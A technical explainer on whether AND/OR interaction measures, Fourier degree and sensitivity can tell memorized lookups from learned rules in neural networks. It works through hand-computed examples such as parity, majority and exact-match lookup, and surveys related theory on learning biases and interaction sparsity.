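# Can the interactions between a neural network's inputs show whether it memorized or learned a rule?

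## Memorizing, generalizing and interactions between inputs

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in the training data. The network can do this by storing the answers, which is called memorization, or by learning a procedure that also works on questions outside that data, which is called generalization. Some researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies why a network gives the output it does, think the difference shows in how the network combines the parts of its input. They think memorized answers depend on many parts at once, through effects that mostly cancel out.

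Suppose two models both answer 43 to the question 17 + 26. One looks up the sum in a table from its training data, and the other adds the digits and carries the one. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) draws the same contrast: a network does better to learn the rule for addition than to store every sum, but it probably has to store the name of France's capital. If all the test questions come from the table, both models can answer them correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

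New questions can distinguish a network that memorized its training data from one that learned a rule, which is why machine learning relies on held-out test sets. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image classifiers from different random starting points on the same randomly assigned labels. The networks made different predictions on unseen images, unlike networks that generalize. But this test only works if the questions are new, and nobody can be sure of that for a language model trained on much of the public internet. The presence of test questions or their answers in the training data is called contamination. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that contamination can, in the worst case, reduce an evaluation to a memory test. The headline accuracy does not show whether this has happened.

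Even a genuine perfect score doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of bits and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of internal units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The result shows that networks with equal scores can differ internally, but it isn't an example of memorization being mistaken for computation, because all 30 had presumably learned the rule.

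### Lookup and computation

A memorized lookup produces an answer stored for particular training examples, with no procedure that carries over to new ones. A generalizing computation produces an answer by a procedure that is also correct on inputs not seen in training. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the contrast a mathematical form through description length, the number of bits a description needs. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever remains to be specified about the data once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis captures some structure only if

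L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below 1,000 has a million, but the instructions for carrying digits stay the same length. Pure lookup is the limiting case, with no compression at all. However, a network can compress its training data without learning a rule that generalizes. Freeborn gives the example of a classifier that compresses its training data by relying on image backgrounds, then fails when the backgrounds change. This shortcut is neither a lookup nor a computation that generalizes, so a test that allows only those two categories will misclassify it.

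*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists many other definitions of memorization for large language models (LLMs), from word-for-word reproduction of training text to "counterfactual" memorization, which is how much a model's predictions on an example change when that example is left out of training. These definitions cover different cases. For example, a model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" exactly as some training document did, even if that document had no effect on its prediction.

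A single network can also both memorize and apply a rule. Farné and colleagues use English verbs as an example. A language model can apply a rule to turn "jump" into "jumped", but it has to store "went". In their mathematical model, a fraction of the training labels are random and the rest follow a rule. The learner has to recall the random labels and apply the rule to new inputs, and with enough spare capacity it can do both. Both processes can even occur on the same question. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a model that computes the correct sum as an intermediate step before giving a wrong one it memorized. Whether a network memorized is therefore a question about a particular answer, and it may not be answerable for the network as a whole.

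### Masking and the AND interaction

Researchers study how a network combines its inputs by hiding some of them and observing the output. They divide the input into variables, such as the words of a prompt or the patches of an image, and mask a variable by replacing it with a neutral baseline value. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average colour of the image collection for a patch and a special mask token for a word. ("DNN" stands for deep neural network.) v(T) denotes the network's output when only the variables in the set T are visible. This output must be a single number, usually the log odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that answer.

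Suppose a language model's input is "She got cold feet before the wedding because she was", and the score is the log odds that the next word is "nervous". The variables are "cold" and "feet", and the other words stay fixed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Visible | Score v | Interaction effect of the visible set |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | −3.0 | (starting point) |
| "cold" | −2.5 | +0.5 |
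| "feet" | −2.8 | +0.2 |
| both words | +2.0 | +4.3 |

With both words hidden the model gives "nervous" a probability of about 5%, and with both visible about 88%. Hardly any of that rise comes from either word alone. The AND interaction of the pair is the part that appears only when both are present:

2.0 − (−2.5) − (−2.8) + (−3.0) = 4.3.

The last term is there because each one-word score already contains the starting point, so subtracting both removes it once too often. For a set S of any size the same bookkeeping gives

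I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The sign flips with each further variable that T leaves out. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, give a three-word case, "piece of cake", which pushes a model towards the meaning "easy". Mask any one of the three words and that effect drops out.

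The effects in the table add up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 4.3 = 5.0, exactly the rise from −3.0 to +2.0. This equality holds in general. When I(S) is summed over all subsets S of a visible set, the score of any smaller set with k fewer variables enters the total with plus and minus signs that sum to (1 − 1)^k = 0, so only the score of the visible set itself remains. This sum counts the empty set as an interaction equal to the fully masked output. The interactions among the visible variables therefore add up to the network's output, both on the full input and on every masked version of it.

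Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to measure the surplus a coalition creates beyond what the smaller coalitions within it create. The dividend is the only measure of AND effects that rebuilds every masked output, according to *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023).

This exact match doesn't show whether the network itself works with phrases like "cold feet", because any function of on-off switches, even a lookup table, has such a decomposition. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) acknowledge this in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, where they describe AND and OR interactions as one possible representation onto which they project whatever the network really does. A different baseline value would also change the scores, and therefore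 the interactions.

### Order, OR interactions, sparsity and cancellation

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it. "Cold feet" has order two and "piece of cake" has order three. Ten variables allow 10 interactions of order one, 252 of order five and one of order ten, so the total for each order can look very different from the average.

Some words are substitutes for each other. In "The girl is happy and excited", another example from Lou and colleagues, either adjective is enough to signal a positive mood. Say the score is 0 with both masked and 2 as soon as at least one is visible. AND interactions describe this clumsily: +2 for "happy", +2 for "excited", and −2 for the pair, to undo the double counting. An OR interaction, which takes effect when at least one of its variables is visible, needs a single +2. Its formula is the AND formula turned inside out, with the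 variables in T hidden instead of shown:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N without T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N is the set of all variables. In practice researchers split the network's output into an AND part and an OR part, apply each formula to its own part, and let an optimizer choose the split that makes the total size of all effects as small as possible.

That choice favours sparsity, meaning that a few interactions account for nearly all of the output. Ten variables allow about 2,000 AND and OR interactions. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) typically extract 50 to 150 from a prompt. Extracting them requires running the network on all 1,024 masked versions of the prompt.

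The same paper defines the quantity that matters most for the argument about memorization, the uncancelled ratio:

ρ = |sum of all interaction effects| / (sum of their absolute values).

When all effects have the same sign, as in "cold feet", ρ is 1. When positive and negative effects offset each other, ρ falls towards zero, and Lou and colleagues take a low value as a sign of noise. But if the sums include every interaction, the numerator is the difference between the scores on the full input and the fully masked one. An input that barely changes the score will therefore get a low ratio even if nothing unusual happens inside the network. The ratio also depends on which types of interaction are used. For the same network behaviour, "happy and excited" scores 1 with OR interactions and one third with AND interactions alone.

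### Two other measures, and a warning about "order"

Some experiments use a measure of interaction between pairs of variables. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) bases this measure on the Shapley interaction index, another tool from game theory. For variables i and j, it measures how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i while a set of m other variables stays visible, averaged over all such sets of size m. The number m is called the context size.

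Fourier coefficients are the weights in a function written as a sum of parity patterns (which depend on whether the number of ones among particular bits is odd or even) or, in tasks such as clock arithmetic, as a sum of waves. Each coefficient is an average over all possible inputs, whereas an AND interaction is computed from one input and its masked versions.

Deng and colleagues use "order" for the context size. Zhang and colleagues use it for the number of variables in an interaction, but their "average k-order output" is the average score with k variables visible. The difference matters because the effect of a pair i, j in a given context is the sum of all AND interactions that contain i, j and any subset of that context. A measurement at context size m therefore combines interactions of every order from 2 to m + 2, in the sense of number of variables. If "cold" and "feet" interacted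 only with each other, the pair's effect would be 4.3 at every context size, and in the largest contexts Deng and colleagues' definition would label this two-word interaction "high order".

The mix-up can also make findings seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues find that networks represent middle orders weakly, while Cheng and colleagues find that networks mainly add middle-order interactions during overfitting, the stage of training when they start to fit peculiarities of their training data. Both findings can be right, because the two groups use "order" to count different things. It is safest to use "order" only for the number of variables in an interaction and to call the other quantity context size.

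### The hypothesis

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that when a network answers by memorized lookup, it relies on high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancel, whereas when it answers by a generalizing computation, it relies on low-order interactions that mostly push the output in the same direction. If this always held, an auditor could tell recall from computation by masking parts of the input, without access to the training data.

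To recognize one training example but none of its neighbours, a network seems to need many details at once, while a rule that works on new inputs presumably reuses small parts in new combinations. There is also some direct evidence that simple interactions generalize better than complex ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and counted an interaction as generalizable if both networks had it with the same sign. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) links complex interactions to overfitting, stating that "complex and mutually offsetting interactions emerge in the over-fitting phase".

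The published claims are more guarded than the strong form. Cheng and colleagues write that generalizable interactions "usually" become scarcer as order rises, and that non-generalizable ones peak at medium orders and are scarce at the very highest. More importantly, an interaction that fails to generalize does not necessarily mean that the network has memorized an answer. An interaction found in only one of two networks may be a stored detail, or it may be harmless noise on top of a sound computation. The odd-or-even task of He and colleagues is also a problem for equating rules with low order, since flipping any single bit changes the correct answer.

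Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote all the papers by Cheng, Deng, Lou and Zhang cited so far, so results obtained by other groups or with other methods deserve extra weight. Researchers can work out mathematically which interactions a lookup table and a rule produce. On small tasks with a known rule, they can also tell which answers a network has stored. Some of these tasks include label noise, meaning deliberately wrong training labels that a network can fit only by memorizing them. Researchers can't be as certain about ordinary networks, but they can track how the interactions change as overfitting sets in, or push training towards one range of orders and see whether generalization suffers. In language models, interactions are harder to measure and ground truth is scarcer. Influence functions provide one check there that doesn't rely on interactions, by estimating how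 a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. The practical test is whether any of these signals can reveal that a model passed an evaluation by recall.

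## What lookup tables and rules look like as interactions

The AND formula works on any function of visible and masked inputs, so we can check the hypothesis without a trained network. We can write down some simple lookup tables and rules and work out their interactions by hand.

### Four functions of three words

Suppose the input has three words and the score is either 1 or 0. An exact-match lookup scores 1 only when all three words are visible, like a model that stored the answer to one complete prompt. A rare-word lookup scores 1 whenever one particular word is visible, like a model that answers a question from the name of an obscure village alone. Parity, the odd-or-even task that He and colleagues used, scores 1 when an odd number of words is visible. Majority scores 1 when at least two words are visible.

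| Function | None visible | One visible | Two visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare word | 0 | 1 if it is the rare word | 1 if they include the rare word | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For parity, each single word has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. Each pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, because two words together score 0, while each alone scores 1. For the triple, the formula adds the score of the full input, subtracts the three pair scores, adds the three single scores and subtracts the empty score, which gives 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. For majority, each single word has an effect of 0, each pair has an effect of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the triple has an effect of 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2.

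| Function | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Uncancelled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | none | +1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Rare word | one of +1 | none | none | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Parity | three of +1 | three of −2 | +4 | 1 | 13 | 1/13, about 8% |
| Majority | none | three of +1 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 1/5, or 20% |

The hypothesis misclassifies two of these examples. Parity is a rule that works on every input, yet it has large high-order effects that nearly cancel, which are supposed to indicate memorization. The rare-word lookup has one low-order effect and no cancellation, which is supposed to indicate a rule. Exact match is high-order, as the hypothesis predicts, but nothing in it cancels.

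Parity looks worse on longer inputs. An interaction of order k has size 2^(k−1), so the absolute values for n words add up to (3^n − 1)/2. For five words, the sum is 121 and the ratio is 1/121. For an even number of words, the ratio is zero because the full input and the empty one get the same score.

Allowing OR interactions raises parity's ratio, but it stays far below that of either lookup. For three words, parity can also be written as the sum of one AND triple of +1, three OR pairs of −1 each and one OR triple of +3. The absolute values add up to 7, so the ratio rises from 1/13 to 1/7.

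The rare-word function, which scores 1 when a particular word is visible, is the correct rule if the task is to report whether that word occurs. Whether it counts as a lookup depends on the task and on how the network came to use it, and the interactions show neither.

### The same functions in the Fourier basis

We can write each input as x = +1 when the word is visible and x = −1 when it is masked. Any function of three such inputs is a weighted sum of eight products: the constant 1, x₁, x₂, x₃, the three products of two inputs, and x₁x₂x₃. The weights are the Fourier coefficients. The number of variables in a product is its degree, the Fourier counterpart of order.

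Parity, with outputs of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, is simply x₁x₂x₃. It has one coefficient, of size 1. The exact-match lookup is

(1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 + x₃)/2,

which multiplies out to all eight products, each with a coefficient of 1/8. Switching its outputs to +1 and −1 as well doesn't tidy it up: the constant becomes −3/4 and the other seven coefficients become 1/4. Majority with outputs of ±1 is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), and the rare-word lookup is just x₁.

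The function with the messiest AND interactions has the simplest Fourier form, while exact match has one AND term but eight Fourier terms. The orders also change. All of the exact-match effect has order 3 in the AND basis, but the degree-3 term accounts for only one seventh of its variance in the Fourier basis, and terms of degrees 1 and 2 account for the rest. Majority has no first-order AND effects, yet three quarters of its Fourier weight (the sum of the squared coefficients) has degree 1.

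Both descriptions are exact, and neither has a better claim to show how a function "really" works.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a network computes parity as the product x₁x₂x₃ of inputs that are ±1, and masking replaces an input with its average value, 0. Every partly masked input then scores 0, because at least one factor is 0. The only AND interaction left is the triple, with an uncancelled ratio of 100%, so parity has the same profile as the exact-match lookup under this baseline. The claim that memorized answers have "complex, cancelling" interactions therefore has no definite meaning without a specified basis and baseline.

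### Two tokens allow nothing above order 2

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Researchers often use it to study memorization because they know the rule exactly. The input is usually two tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), one for each number. Two input variables have three non-empty subsets, the largest containing both variables, so no interaction can have an order above 2.

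A lookup table needs both numbers to find the right entry, and the rule needs both to compute the sum. If masking either number leaves the network no better than chance, almost the whole effect belongs to the pair in both cases, so even an exact measurement of the interaction's order can't distinguish them.

More variables would leave more room for a difference, but the number of variables is partly the researcher's choice. "17 + 26" has two variables if each number is one token and four if each digit is. Order counts input variables, so it can rise without the idea becoming harder. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small ball that covers a few pixels and a large ball that covers many. The large ball is a high-order pattern for the network, but people find both equally easy to recognize.

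### A complete table is the same function as the rule

A more basic limit is that no measure computed only from inputs and outputs can distinguish two programs that compute the same function. Suppose one program adds numbers below 100 by carrying digits and another looks up each sum in a complete table. They give the same output for every input, so interactions of every order, the uncancelled ratio and Fourier coefficients are also the same for both.

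The two programs could react differently to a blank or a special mask token, since neither is a number below 100, but the difference would come from how each program handles an input it wasn't built for. Even two tables would have different interactions if one returned 0 for unknown entries and the other returned the average sum.

The remaining options are to test the network on inputs outside its training data or to look inside it. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) studies a version of the first. A model learns from pairs of symbols that "AA" belongs to one class and "AB" to another, so the rule is whether the two symbols match. The test then uses symbols that never appeared in training, such as "CC". A table of training pairs has no entry for "CC", but the rule still applies because it doesn't depend on the symbols' names. Interaction order wouldn't distinguish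 the table from the rule here, because both are functions of two tokens.

Their analysis also shows that a network can fall between a lookup table and a rule. It covers a simplified transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) in which only the last layer learns. The network's score on a new pair is an ideal rule's score plus an error caused by symbols that happen to recur across training examples. If the error is small enough, the network still gives the rule's answer. The pattern of recurrence matters as well as the amount, so two training sets can use every symbol equally often, with equally many overlaps, and still lead to different performance on new symbols.

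Researchers have used the second option, looking inside the network, to identify the procedures that small networks learned for modular addition and parity.

### Why high order could still go with memorization

The hypothesis may still hold as a claim about what usually happens. Networks don't have to store examples through high-order effects, but they may tend to, and there are decent reasons to expect this.

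One reason is that there are so many complex patterns. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) notes that n variables have "n choose k" sets of size k. With 25 variables, there are 25 sets of size 1, 300 of size 2, 2,300 of size 3 and about 5.2 million of size 12. If 20 training examples have coin-flip labels, any given parity pattern fits all 20 with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The expected number of perfect fits is therefore about 0.00002 among single variables and about five among parities of 12 variables. A network that searches among complex patterns will find some that match its training data only by chance.

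The number of possible sets falls again at the highest orders, since only one set contains all 25 variables. Chance fits should therefore be most common at the middle orders, rather than always increasing with the number of variables. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that non-generalizable interactions peak at medium orders.

An AND pattern may also need to be high-order to pick out a single training example, because a shorter pattern would fire on other examples and disturb their answers. In random strings of bits, a pattern that requires k particular bit values appears in 1/2^k of the inputs, so picking out about one example among 1,000 takes roughly ten bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The required order depends on how rare the features are, and it can be far below the length of the input. For example, a word that occurs in only one training document is enough to identify that document.

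The cancellation part of the hypothesis also has a plausible source in stored exceptions to a rule. In an invented example, a network scores the mood of a ten-word review by adding 0.2 for each cheerful word, and one review with ten cheerful words is deliberately mislabeled. The rule gives that review +2.0, but the network has to output −2.0. If it stores the exception as a pattern of all ten words, that pattern needs an effect of −4.0. The effects then sum to −2.0 and their absolute values sum to 6.0, so the uncancelled ratio is one third.

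This mechanism disappears if the stored answer agrees with the rule. A memorized bonus of +1.0 on a correctly labelled review pushes in the same direction as the ten words, so the ratio stays at 100%. This matters for contaminated tests, where most of the memorized answers are correct.

### Staircases and leaps

If networks learn low-order rules quickly and high-order ones slowly or never, that is another reason to doubt that high-order effects in a trained network come from a rule.

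Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study functions that depend on only a few of d inputs, without the network knowing which few. They compare two functions of four inputs:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Both functions have degree 4. The first is a staircase, so training can detect z₁ by itself, which makes z₂ easier to find through the product z₁z₂, and so on up to z₄. The second is a parity. Knowing three or fewer of its inputs gives no information about the output, so the network has to find all four together.

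A function's leap complexity is the largest number of new variables that any of its products adds to those already seen, with the products taken in the order that keeps this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. The conjecture is that ordinary fully connected networks with d inputs need about d^max(leap − 1, 1) training steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the parity. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain functions of inputs drawn from a bell curve, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 binary inputs and a function that adds products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, the error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the next group of variables.

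Degree alone therefore doesn't make a rule hard to learn. A 14th-degree product can be within reach if lower products lead up to it. Applied to the four functions above, the measure even points the wrong way for the hypothesis. Three-bit parity has leap 3, while exact match contains every product and so has leap 1, as do majority and the rare-word lookup. (The conjecture excludes some special combinations of coefficients, so a leap of 1 is no guarantee for each individual function.)

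This theory also doesn't cover memorization. In the analysis, the network gets a fresh random example at every step, so it never sees the same example repeatedly and can't learn it by heart. The results describe which rules are easy to find, but not how a network stores exceptions when it passes over the same data many times. Abbe and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### The minimum-degree bias

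*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies which function a network learns from a fixed set of training inputs that leaves out one whole region of the possible inputs. Many functions fit the training inputs perfectly. The paper reports that several kinds of network learn the one with as little Fourier weight as possible on the highest degrees, then on the next highest, and so on down.

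Suppose a network is trained to compute the product x₀x₁, with inputs of ±1, but its training data leaves out the case where both are −1. The simpler function x₀ + x₁ − 1 matches the product on the three remaining cases (+1 for (1, 1) and −1 for the two mixed cases), but gives −3 instead of +1 on the withheld case. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on this task with 13 irrelevant inputs added, and they learned something very close to the simpler function. The researchers proved that the same happens under certain conditions for random-features models (networks in which only the last layer is trained) and two kinds of linear network.

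This bias helps the hypothesis in one way. A network won't use a high-degree term when a lower-degree one fits the data, so any high-degree terms need an explanation. But the example also shows that low order doesn't necessarily mean understanding. The network learned a low-degree shortcut that is neither a lookup table nor the right rule. Its accuracy on the training region is perfect, and only the withheld case shows the mistake.

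The bias was weaker in ordinary multi-layer networks and in some transformers with causal attention, in which each position can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. When Abbe and colleagues removed the position information from such a transformer and froze the first of two relevant inputs, the learned function kept 55% of the higher-degree term. With the two inputs in other positions, it kept almost none. The bias also weakens when the function uses nearly all of the available inputs. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) studies inputs with more than two possible values and finds a clear bias only when the tokens are roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on a circle.

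A training curriculum can also make a high-order rule learnable. Abbe and colleagues taught a network the parity of 30 bits by starting with inputs that contained very few −1s and gradually allowing more. Without that curriculum, the same network failed even with 100,000 examples. A trained network can therefore contain a rule of order 30, and someone who inspected only its interactions couldn't tell that it had learned the rule through a curriculum.

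### Low sensitivity in transformers

For transformers, much of the theory uses sensitivity instead of degree. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Its average over all inputs is the average sensitivity. For functions with outputs of ±1, this equals the sum of (degree × squared coefficient) over all Fourier terms, so functions with more of their squared weight on high-degree terms have higher average sensitivity. Parity of n bits has the maximum, n, since every flip changes the answer. Majority's average sensitivity grows only like the square root of n.

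*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile to small changes in its weights. If the weights are randomly perturbed by a tiny amount, then for long enough inputs the mean squared change in the output is at least about (average sensitivity)/n, where n is the input length, minus a small correction that shrinks as the network gets wider. This bound is close to 1 for parity, so even a tiny perturbation changes the output substantially, while for majority the bound goes to zero as inputs get longer. Training therefore has to find a much smaller region of weights to learn parity than to learn majority.

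They also generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and smaller training sets made the difference larger.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) also prove a theorem about simplified transformers in the limit where training resembles a fixed linear method. In this limit, lower-degree terms are learned at least as fast as higher-degree ones when both degrees are odd or both are even. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues call this bias "weak" because the theorem doesn't rank degree 3 against degree 2.

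In one of their experiments, which is directly relevant to lookups, the label could be read either from one telltale token or from the balance among many other tokens. When the telltale token appeared three times per sequence, using it was the less sensitive option, and the network used it. Its accuracy fell to 0 when the test sequences contained the wrong label's telltale token. When the telltale token appeared only once and the balance among the others was clearer, the network used the balance. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore lead a network to use either a robust cue or the equivalent of the rare-word lookup, depending on the data.

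A larger problem with linking low sensitivity to the hypothesis is that an exact-match lookup has almost no average sensitivity. With 20 bits, flipping any bit changes the answer at the stored input, flipping one particular bit changes it at each of the 20 neighbours, and no flip changes it at the other million or so inputs. The average is 40 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.00004, compared with 20 for parity and about 10 for a table of coin-flip labels for every possible input. So the theory implies a bias in transformers against dense tables of random answers, but not against storing a few isolated ones.

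Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) made this asymmetry more precise in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by studying sensitivity at each input rather than the average. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs at which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, so almost no setting of the weights computes it at every length. The function that reports the first bit has none either, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. An exact-match lookup has this property at nearly every input, so the theorem does not rule it out. In their experiments, transformers learned majority and, at moderate lengths, the first-bit function, but not parity.

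Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found that the bias toward simple functions can keep transformers from learning the right rule. They flipped some input bits at random during training and then tested on clean inputs. The transformers did well on parities and majorities of a few bits, but typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy test data was close to the best possible. For such functions, the best predictor under noise is usually simpler than the true function, and the transformers learned the simpler one.

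These biases are tendencies, and transformers do learn sensitive rules. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) describes transformers trained to decode QR codes, a task of medium sensitivity, and cites earlier successes in arithmetic and symbolic integration. Intermediate steps help greatly. Hahn and Rofin let a transformer write down the running parity after each bit. Each step combined just one new bit with the previous result, so it had low sensitivity, and the network stayed robust to nudges even with inputs of about 300 bits. A model that reasons in writing can thus follow a rule that has very high order from question to answer but low order at every step, so whether its interactions look complex or simple depends on which output the researcher scores.

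### When high order would point to memorization

High-order interactions are evidence of memorization only if the correct rule is low-order in the same basis, with the same variables and the same baseline. That assumption is reasonable for a sentiment score that mostly adds up the contributions of single words, doubtful for long arithmetic done in one step, and false for parity. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't check the assumption directly, but they could compare the network with one known to generalize on the same task.

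For a lookup to have high order, the stored examples also have to be hard to recognize from a few features. Random bit strings are hard to recognize this way because it takes many bits to single one out. Natural text is often easier, since a name, a date or an odd phrase can identify a document, and the lookup then has low order. So low order is weaker evidence of a rule than high order is of memorization, even on a task where the rule is known to be simple.

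Cancellation also requires a stored answer that conflicts with the output the rest of the network would produce. Deliberately adding label noise creates such conflicts, so it should be the most favourable setting for the hypothesis. Success there would not necessarily carry over to a model that has memorized correct answers.

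## Sparse interactions: how they are measured and what sparsity shows

Interactions in a function of three words are easy to calculate by hand, but a real prompt has too many sets of words for that. To compute every AND interaction among n variables, researchers must run the network on all 2^n masked versions of the input. That is 1,024 runs for ten words, about a million for 20, and about a trillion for 40, which would take 35 years at 1,000 runs per second. Researchers therefore either measure the interactions among a few variables exactly, or assume that most interactions are close to zero and search for the rest. Each approach can miss some kinds of memorized answer.

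### Ten words at a time

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), Ren, Gao and colleagues, again including Quanshi Zhang, used the exact approach on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They took 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and cut each one off just before a meaningful word, which the model had to predict. The variables were ten meaningful words in each passage, and the other words stayed visible in every run. They dropped passages where the model predicted a word like "the", or where masking all ten words barely lowered the score. For 3D scans of motorbikes, the variables were hand-marked parts such as the seat and the front wheel.

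Keeping a word visible can make an interaction's measured order lower than its true order, but never higher. If the word w is never masked, the measured effect of a set S is I(S) + I(S ∪ {w}). Suppose a model recalls a passage from a village's name combined with two common words nearby. If the name is among the ten variables but the two common words always stay visible, this third-order interaction is measured as first-order.

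### The sparsity theorem

Ten variables allow 1,023 AND interactions. Ren and colleagues counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one, and found an average of about 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions per passage for the three models. The counts varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 per prompt, but their count also includes OR interactions.

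Ren and colleagues also proved that interactions must be sparse when three conditions hold. In these conditions, "output" means the rise in the score above its value when every input is masked.

- **No very complex interactions:** every interaction of more than M variables is zero, for some M smaller than n.
- **Rising output:** the average output never falls as more variables become visible.
- **Gradual loss:** if the number of visible variables drops from m to m′, the average output stays at or above (m′/m)^p times its earlier value, for some constant p. With p = 1, half the words give at least half the output, and with p = 2 they give at least a quarter.

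The proof uses the fact that the average output with m visible variables is a weighted sum of the total effects at each order. The last two conditions keep this average between zero and m^p times the average output for a single visible variable, which limits how large the total at each order can be. Let A be the total effect at order k, τ the smallest size that counts as salient, and η the uncancelled ratio for that order alone. The absolute values then add up to |A|/η. Each salient interaction takes up at least τ of that, so

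number of salient interactions of order k ≤ |A| / (τη).

For example, if the 252 fifth-order effects of ten variables sum to 2 and the threshold is 0.1, a ratio of 0.5 means that at most 40 of them can be salient. A ratio of 0.05 raises the limit to 400, which rules out nothing because there are only 252 effects. The theorem is therefore weakest when effects cancel, which the hypothesis associates with memorization. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the limit rises in this case, but note that it stays well below the number of possible interactions unless the ratio is exponentially small.

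The full theorem limits |A| to roughly n^(p+δ) times the average one-variable output. δ depends on the interaction totals, so the limit can't be calculated from the three conditions alone.

In the experiments, the average output rose with the number of visible words in 85% to 90% of passages, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. For the language models, the calculated limits averaged 184 to 293 salient interactions per passage, several times the number the researchers found. Passages that didn't meet the rising-output condition had more salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but this is still a small share of the 1,023 possible, so sparsity is evidently more common than the theorem guarantees.

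### Sparse lookups and dense rules

A test for memorization can't assume the condition against very complex interactions, because the strong hypothesis predicts such interactions when a network memorizes. Ren and colleagues justify the condition by saying that an AND relationship among 100 variables would be an over-fitted pattern, which networks don't commonly learn. In the experiments M was 9, so the condition excluded only the interaction of all ten words, which is the one interaction that an exact-match lookup on those words would have.

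The gradual-loss condition excludes more lookups. A function that scores 1 with all ten words visible and 0 with nine violates it for every value of p. So does any function that responds only to a particular combination of two or more words, because its average output for single words is zero. A network can still satisfy the condition if it adds such a lookup to strong enough single-word effects. A rare-word lookup satisfies all three conditions with p = 1, because its average output is proportional to the number of visible words.

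Lookups can be sparse whether or not the theorem applies to them. Exact match has a single AND interaction, the fewest a non-constant function can have. Parity is a rule, but it has 1,023 non-zero interactions for ten variables.

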